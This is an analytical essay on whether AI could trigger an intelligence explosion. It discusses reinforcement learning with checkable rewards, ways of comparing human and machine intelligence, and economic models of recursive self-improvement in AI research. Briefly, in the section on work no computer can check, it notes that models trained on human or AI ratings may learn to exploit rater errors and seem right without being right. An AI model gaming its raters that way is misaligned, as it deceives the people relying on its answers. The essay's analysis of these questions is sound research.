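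Silver's team also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught program was playing better. In Go, predicting people well and playing well are different skills. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can apply them millions of times with little computation, whereas most human work has no such rules.

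### Training on answers that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming come closest to Go, because a computer can often check an answer that it could not have found. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, engineers give a base model a problem and have it write several attempts. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. People supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but they don't have to supply worked solutions, so a model could in principle find methods that no person has used.

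Researchers disagree about whether it does so. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions given this training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will probably fail on the first try, but it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

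The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

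Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose that a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to zero, because attempts at B so rarely earned a reward. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and very probably B, while the trained model can solve only A.

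Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems in one set, the base model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them. Six training algorithms gave much the same result. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but adds no new kinds of reasoning.

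A small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Learning from a stronger model can therefore pass an ability from one machine to another, but it can't explain how the first machine got that ability.

*ProRL* (2025), a later paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, disputes this conclusion. The team trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mixture of problems, including logic puzzles. The base model failed some puzzles on every attempt, while the trained model nearly always solved them. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the base model already handled well, training narrowed the model's range, as Yue and colleagues had found. Both results could therefore be right if short training on familiar problems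 narrows a model's range and longer training on unfamiliar ones extends it.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure instead. When they counted a mathematics answer as correct only if the reasoning was also valid, the trained model stayed ahead on competition problems even with 1,024 attempts. They used another language model to check the reasoning, which let them cover far more answers than anybody could read, though it may have misjudged some.

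A more basic difficulty is that a model gets no reward to learn from if all its attempts at a problem fail. One possible solution is a curriculum, in which the model starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones once it sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that this can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

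Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right one time in ten. It would need about 10^20 attempts to get the whole proof right. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, about one attempt in eight succeeds. The base model could already do every step, but in practice it would never have produced the proof without the training. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems with fairly short solutions, and they list longer interaction with an environment among the things current training lacks. Their result is good evidence about the methods and models of early 2025, but weak evidence for a permanent limit.

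### New results in mathematics

Problems that no person had solved are a better test than competition problems, because the model can't have read the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to suggest changes to a program and automatic tests to select the improvements. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that also works as a building block for larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

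In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. They did so almost without human help, after feedback on a first attempt. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result. Lean doesn't check whether the proved statement is the one Erdős had in mind, so people still had to do that. His original wording was faulty, and mathematicians had only recently worked out what he probably meant, which helps explain why nobody had solved the problem earlier.

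Claims that nobody has checked deserve much less weight. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions in published papers that the mathematician who runs the list of problems didn't know about. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers secret for a week. OpenAI at first believed that six of its model's answers were probably correct, then dropped one after reading what experts had written. Its confidence in the other five was its own opinion rather than a verification.

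The proof for problem 728 shows that a system that started by learning from human text can prove something no person had proved. This holds whichever side is right about reinforcement learning. If such training adds new reasoning, it took the system beyond its human sources. If it only makes a model more reliable, the base model could already have found the proof just from learning to predict human text. The proof doesn't show that machines can outdo the best mathematicians, because few of those mathematicians had tried the problem.

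### Work that no computer can check

Mathematics may be a misleading guide to the rest of human work. Ord observes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on verifiable rewards, and that without them "performance may plateau". If that happens, even unlimited computing power would not make a machine better than people at everything. He also notes that training data in many fields lack a lot of information, especially knowledge that depends on context or that people, like Dreyfus's experienced driver, can't put into words.

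Where no program can check a model's answers, engineers can ask people to rate them. This brings back a human limit, but a higher one than imitation does, because judging is often easier than doing. Most people can recognize a good joke even if they can't write one, so their ratings could train a model to be funnier than they are. The ratings stop helping once people can no longer tell which of two answers is better. Beyond that point, the model may get better at seeming right without being right more often.

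Another language model can do the rating instead, using a list of criteria. This is faster and cheaper, but the model being trained learns to exploit the rater's errors as well as to satisfy the criteria. Skills from mathematics and programming may also carry over to other fields. A model that has learned to look for mistakes in a proof might find more of them in a legal argument, though it would still have to learn which mistakes matter to a judge.

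The boundary between checkable and uncheckable work isn't fixed. Researchers can measure the results of forecasting and persuasion, for example. The main obstacle in such cases is that each result is slow or expensive to get. A computer can check a million sums in less than a second, but a forecast about next year's election gives only one result, and not until next year. A training method that needs millions of rewards can't easily use questions like that.

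AI research contains both kinds of work. A test can show within minutes whether a new version of a program runs faster, and within days whether a small model has learned more from the same text. Finding out whether a line of research was worth pursuing takes much longer, and researchers may still disagree years later. If Ord's plateau is real, machines could become far better than people at carrying out experiments while remaining no better at choosing which ones to do.

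## Whether people and machines can be placed on one scale

Suppose machines become far better than people at carrying out experiments but remain worse at choosing which ones to do. It is not obvious whether such machines are more intelligent than people, and some critics think the question has no answer. If they are right, Chalmers's argument has a problem, because he defines both AI+ and AI++ by comparison with the most intelligent human.

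### Many kinds of intelligence

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single quantity like loudness. He challenges anyone who disagrees to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly therefore expects new machines to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, meaning they will think in ways we don't.

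He is right that many pairs of minds can't be ranked until somebody decides how much each skill counts, as officials do for the decathlon. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure uses a set of weights to score every possible agent, but the weights, and therefore the rankings, depend on the choice of reference machine.

Other pairs can be ranked without deciding how much each skill counts. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, and better at something, it ranks higher whatever weight each skill gets. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an example, because he defined it as surpassing every person at all intellectual activities. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning, at least for a machine that is better at everything.

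Kelly doubts that anyone will build a single machine that outdoes people at every mental task. Engineers always face trade-offs, he argues, so a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones at their own jobs. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group outdo people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

Trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed. The scissors on a Swiss army knife are poor because the knife has to fit in a pocket, but a workshop can have good scissors and a good saw. Installing a chess program on a computer doesn't make its calculator worse. A machine that can choose between many specialised programs could be better than people at a great many things, if it chooses well.

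The essay also lists more than twenty kinds of possible mind. One of them can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one, and so on. This is the sequence an intelligence explosion requires, and Kelly couldn't describe it without assuming that some minds are greater than others.

### Why human intelligence has its particular shape

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) better explains why people and machines are hard to compare. He traces many features of human intelligence to three limits: people live short lives, each has only one brain, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

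People have to learn from little data because life is short. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and people have to recognise dangers such as tigers without first seeing thousands of examples. By contrast, the language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

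People have only one brain, so they divide problems into manageable parts. Mathematicians have shown by computer that any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern and fill a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their method fits into a booklet.

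Finally, because people can't copy their brains, they need language, teaching and writing. Machines can pass on what they have learned directly.

The table solves the cube in fewer moves, but the booklet takes less memory, so which method is more intelligent depends on which of these we count. Ord describes a similar disagreement about AI in general. Most benchmarks measure what a system can do, but Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. A child who recognises tigers after seeing one picture might therefore be more intelligent than a program that needed 10,000 pictures, even if the program now makes fewer mistakes.

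Griffiths concludes that one "flavor of intelligence" will remain uniquely human even if machines become superhuman. But he doesn't claim that people can solve problems machines can't. He says the problems people face are a subset of those that machines might face. A space probe with little power and a slow radio link would have much the same limits as a person. An intelligence explosion doesn't require this human kind of intelligence, since a chip designed with the help of an enormous table can be just as fast as one designed by an ingenious engineer.

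### The general factor in people

The best evidence for a single scale of human intelligence is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in 1904 and attributed it to general intelligence, which he called g.

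One way to measure g is to look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for a share of

r + (1 − r)/k

If ten tests each correlate with one another at 0.5, a general factor accounts for 55% of the variation in scores. Studies of people usually find 40 to 50%, so a large part of the variation is specific to particular kinds of test.

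A general factor doesn't prove that there is any general ability in the brain. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern appears if tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them equally, two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. This is close to the human figure, although none of the 100 abilities is general. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause. A summary is still useful for ranking people, but it may not apply to minds with a different set of abilities.

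### The general factor in language models

Language models have a general factor too, and it is stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, with the general factor accounting for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it accounted for 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the result depends on the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the average correlation was only 0.56 and language modelling and reasoning formed separate factors.

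Ilić and Gignac give some reasons why their factor might be so strong. None of their tests measured spatial ability, so the tests resembled each other more than the tests in a full human battery do. Models also don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds of questions, and chance affects their scores less. Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because it may partly reflect how much the models have learned.

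Models also can't be treated as a random sample of people would be, because later models are better at nearly everything. Their scores on different tests can rise together for that reason, just as the primary school children with the biggest feet know the most words because they are older. Krakauer examined 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. When he subtracted the score that a model's release date would predict, the share fell to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but most of it remains.

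The factor may be weakening as developers train models specifically for reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer admits that four models are too few to confirm the change.

After removing the general factor, he also found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the average remaining correlation to about −1/4, whether or not the models specialise. The pattern of correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic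 and programming, while arithmetic and advanced science were strongly negatively correlated.

### Why a shared factor does not put people on the same axis

A general factor describes how the members of one group differ from each other. It can't show that two groups differ from each other in that way. On an English vocabulary test, a high score among native speakers with similar schooling is a sign of verbal ability. Among foreign students, it mostly reflects how long they have studied English. A native speaker and a foreign student who both score 60 know about the same number of English words but may have very different verbal ability.

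Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. They often model a person's score on question i as

score on question i = τ_i + λ_i × W + noise

where W is the trait they want to measure, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects that trait, and τ_i is the score somebody would get with W at zero. To compare two groups on W, they need τ_i and λ_i to be the same in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as a human trait without checking this first. For example, if a model has read the answers during training, its τ_i will be higher than a person's, and the same score will be evidence of less ability.

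The condition can fail badly. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the values of λ_i on a personality test differed substantially between language models and people. Ability tests may work better because their questions, such as sums, have correct answers, unlike personality items such as "I feel comfortable around people". But even if one factor explained all the variation among models, that wouldn't show whether people lie on the same axis.

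This matters only if we want to infer a hidden trait. If a machine and a person translate the same letter, we can compare the translations without knowing W for either of them. But we can't assume that the better translator will also be better at something else.

### One capacity that improves itself

Chalmers anticipated this difficulty and gave a version of the argument that doesn't use the notion of intelligence. It relies only on a specific capacity G, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that people care about. His definitions determine how closely G and H must be related.

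Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. Chalmers requires two things:

- People can create a system with more G than their own, and from then on a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating G. In symbols, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- For any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system reaches it.

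He calls the relation in the first condition strict tracking and the one in the second loose tracking. If the first machine has δ times as much G as people do, each later generation can multiply G by at least δ again. G therefore grows without limit, and because of loose tracking, so does H.

H can loosely track G even when the correlation between them is low. Suppose H rises by one point for every two points of G, but luck moves it up or down by as much as ten points. Among systems with nearly the same G, the correlation will be close to zero, yet a system with 1,000 more points of G will certainly have more H. Conversely, G and H may have a correlation of 0.9 among today's systems, and H could still stop rising at some level, however much G increased. The strong general factor in present models is encouraging for Chalmers, but it can't rule out such a limit.

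Loose tracking also doesn't show that H will explode soon. Suppose G rises by 10% with each generation. If H is proportional to G, it grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If H is proportional to the square root of G, the same increase takes 97 generations. If H is the logarithm of G to base 10, and people have a G of 10, their H is 1. Raising H to 100 then requires a G of 10^100, which takes 2,392 generations, or almost 4,800 years at two years per generation. Chalmers's second condition holds in all three cases, but by "soon after" he means within decades.

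Two of Chalmers's refinements make the argument easier to defend. First, the relation between G and H has to hold only for some type of system that people could build, not for all systems. Second, G may track the capacity to create systems with H instead of H itself. For example, skill at programming enabled people to write the first world-class chess programs, even though they couldn't have beaten those programs themselves.

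The first condition is much harder to satisfy. If a 10% gain in G leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The argument therefore still depends on the proportionality thesis, even without a general measure of intelligence. But the thesis becomes easier to test, since researchers can measure whether better programming systems help produce still better ones without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

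### Rankings and quantities

Strict tracking also needs numbers whose ratios mean something, not only a ranking, so that we can say one system has 10% more programming ability than another. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster but not by how much. Celsius temperatures show how much warmer one day is than another, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water.

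Ord uses chess ratings to show how easily people overlook this problem. Behind the ratings is a model in which every player has a strength, s, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If draws are ignored, the Elo rating is a logarithm of strength:

Elo = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. If a chess program gains 50 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising by a third every year and tenfold in eight years. Ord notes that people sometimes claim chess programs are improving "only linearly", when they could equally well say exponentially. He doubts that either description is the right one.

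Whether Chalmers's first condition seems to hold can depend on the choice of scale. If every generation of chess programs is twice as strong as the one before, the gains in strength are proportionate. On the Elo scale, each generation adds about 120 points, which is 6% of 2,000 but less than 5% of 2,500, so the gains appear to diminish. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change all these percentages without affecting any game.

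Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. If a quantity rises to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so strength and Elo would both show this. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on which of the two is used.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, is an attempt to put all AI models on one scale. No single benchmark is suitable for every model, because old models fail the new benchmarks completely and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones. But many models have taken several benchmarks, and these overlaps link the results, much as two tennis players who have never met can be compared through opponents they have both played. A statistical procedure estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so a model gets a higher index value if it does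 well on difficult benchmarks.

The numbers are partly a matter of choice. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150, but could have chosen 30 and 50. It would therefore be a mistake to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as it would be to say that 23°C is 15% hotter than 20°C.

Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and uses S-shaped logistic curves to convert it into expected benchmark scores. On these curves, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, which differs between benchmarks. If ten points triple the odds on some benchmark, a model that starts at 50% will reach 75% after ten points and 90% after twenty. The index is therefore more like an Elo rating than a strength, and a steady rise in it can mean exponential growth in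 the odds.

People would be hard to add to the index because it gives each benchmark a single difficulty, which works only if people and models find the same benchmarks hard. A visual puzzle may be easy for a child and hard for a language model that easily answers questions in organic chemistry, so no single ranking of the two tests by difficulty fits both the child and the model.

### What a time horizon measures

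METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses human working time as a more intuitive unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

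METR stressed in a January 2026 note that the horizon isn't how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026 METR added that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

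A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, because hours have a natural zero, but it doesn't follow that the model is twice as intelligent. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and it is far from clear that it can also measure people. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* finds no sense in which the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt could be described by the length of their time horizons. A slow, conscientious clerk might complete longer tasks than a brilliant but erratic inventor.

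The horizon also depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. METR's tasks mostly involve professional work on a computer. Epoch AI reports a calculation by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu that, if measured on chess, AI systems would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and would have horizons of decades now. A long horizon on chess did not mean that the systems of the early 1990s could do a day's office work.

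Even an infinite time horizon wouldn't mean infinite intelligence. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. It will complete half of 69-hour tasks, so its time horizon is 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. A spreadsheet program already has an infinite horizon for adding columns of figures.

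Ord compares an infinite METR horizon to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from how something is measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it. Similarly, an infinite horizon would mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. Ord also points out that the horizon measures duration rather than speed, so a longer one need not shorten the generation time. A machine that made no mistakes in its research could still take just as long to produce its successor.

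## Whether machine work can replace human research

To cause an intelligence explosion, machines have to do enough AI research that progress is no longer limited by human researchers. They don't have to think like people or be measurable on the same scale of intelligence. Most attempts to calculate what would happen next start from an equation that an economist wrote to describe research by people.

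### Jones's research equation

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. As Ord gives it, it is

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how fast it rises. In models of AI research, A is usually the efficiency of AI programs, meaning how much work they get out of a given amount of computing.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
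- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers.
- β, which is greater than 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down. According to Jones, technology had still grown exponentially because it had also let the population grow exponentially, which supplied more researchers.

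AI could supply them much faster. If C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, their labour is L = C × A, because programs that are twice as efficient do twice as much research on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent 1 + λ − β is usually called r. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and slower if r is lower. If r is above 1, which happens when λ exceeds β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

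Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.3. If the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 19% less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into about 5.3 years. If λ is only 0.4, r is 0.9, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. (In reality, limits on computing and on the generation time would stop the process before infinity.)

Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the machines become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

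To test whether λ exceeds β, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Each has a wide uncertainty range, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. On these figures, an explosion is possible but far from assured, even if machines replace researchers completely.

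### When people remain necessary

Complete replacement is a strong assumption. Writing L = C × A also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few good ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

Suppose instead that a research project takes ten days, three of which are work that only people can do. If machines did the rest instantly, the project would still take three days, so machines could make it at most 3.3 times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

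Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. If H is human labour, M is machine labour and s is the human share, research output is

R = [s × H^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both kinds of exponent, (σ−1)/σ and σ/(σ−1), equal −1, and the formula becomes

R = 1 / (s/H + (1−s)/M)

Suppose H and M both start at 1, so that R is also 1, and s is 0.3. Ten times as much machine labour raises R to 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07), or 2.70. A hundred times as much raises it to 3.26. With unlimited machine labour, the second term disappears and R is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase.

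This calculation leaves people where they were. But the researchers who used to do the other seven days' work are now free, and if they all help with the remaining three days' work, there are 3.3 times as many people to do it. It then takes 0.9 days, and the project goes 11 times faster. Tadepalli's model assumes that companies move their researchers in this way, so its maximum is higher. The table shows both versions for σ = 0.5:

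| Share of the work that needs people | Maximum output if people stay at their old tasks | Maximum output if everyone moves to the work that needs people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column is optimistic, because someone who has spent years fixing slow code may be bad at deciding which research to pursue, and a decision that takes one person an hour doesn't take ten people six minutes.

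The elasticity of substitution between human and machine work (σ) matters as much as the human share. With a human share of 30% and the amount of human work fixed, research output can rise to at most 1.5 times its current level if σ is 0.25, but to 123 times if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, there is no maximum.

Once research output is close to its maximum, L in Jones's equation stops growing and progress slows again, just as it does with a fixed human staff. When σ is below 1, a permanent human share of the work, however small, therefore turns the explosion into a single speed-up. The speed-up could still be enormous. If people were needed for only 1% of the work, AI companies would have the equivalent of a hundred times their present research staff, even at the lower figure in the table.

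### If the human share keeps shrinking

The human share of research need not be permanent, and Tadepalli shows that an explosion can occur while humans still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. Whenever research effort doubles, AI programs have to become at least twice as efficient, and the maximum set by the remaining human work has to at least double.

Making machines more efficient can't substitute for teaching them new tasks, or vice versa. If machines become more efficient but don't learn new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If machines learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work, and total research labour doesn't grow.

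To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people. One doubling would cut a human share of 30% to 12% and raise the maximum in the last column of the table from 11 to about 69 times.

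After removing the horizon growth that came from more computing, Tadepalli estimates that doubling research effort doubles the maximum 3.45 times, when one doubling would be enough for an explosion. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07 doublings, much closer to that threshold. He then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range for each input, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a probability. The greatest source of uncertainty is efficiency growth at a fixed level of performance, with estimates ranging from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

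The estimate for the human share is probably too optimistic. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to see that a proposed experiment isn't worth running. Tadepalli's assumption implies that machines took over every ten-minute task years ago, but this kind of judgement may be among the last things they learn. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, where a computer can often check the result. If even a small part of research doesn't follow the trend, the human share will stop shrinking once only that part is left.

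### Computing power for experiments

Computing power could also be a bottleneck, because AI researchers test ideas by training models. The formula for human and machine labour applies here, with experiments in place of people. If σ is 0.5 and experiments have a share of 0.3, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers with a fixed supply of chips could raise output by a factor of at most 3.3. The higher maximum of 11 doesn't apply, because spare researchers can't be converted into chips. Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out of his model.

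But better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this effect in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries, companies buy more of it for each researcher. If salaries double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by doubling the computing per researcher, σ is 1. A larger increase means that one can more easily replace the other, and a smaller increase means that each depends more on the other.

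Whitfill and Wu calculated a σ of 2.58, which would mean six times as much computing per researcher in that example. Computing power would then not be a bottleneck, and an explosion would occur if λ exceeds β, as in the simple case.

But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model. If a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its newest model takes ten times as much computing to train, it can't run any more of these experiments. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill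 and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

The data don't settle which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every observation, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. On the other hand, allowing for the size of the largest models changed σ greatly, which should not have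 happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models behave. If machines become much better than people at making these predictions, full-size experiments will matter less, but the machines would still have to wait for the tests they do run. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated a searcher that always picked the best available hypothesis. It still needed about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

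There is also evidence that better algorithms depend on larger training runs. According to figures Tadepalli cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues explained a 6,930-fold improvement in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If companies stopped adding computing power, new algorithms of this type might bring little improvement, however many machines were looking for them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they were working at ever larger scales. They would have had more reason to look for other kinds if the supply of chips had been fixed.

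### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort each improvement in AI adds. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. In their model, it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which corresponds to λ/β. They put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
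2. The proportional increase in research effort from one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher than its predecessor would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

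Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research has not reached self-sustaining acceleration, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

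Their conclusion depends on uncertain growth estimates. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Putting this into their formula raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

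The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the gain per point to keep rising, so the latest points may already bring a larger gain than the average.

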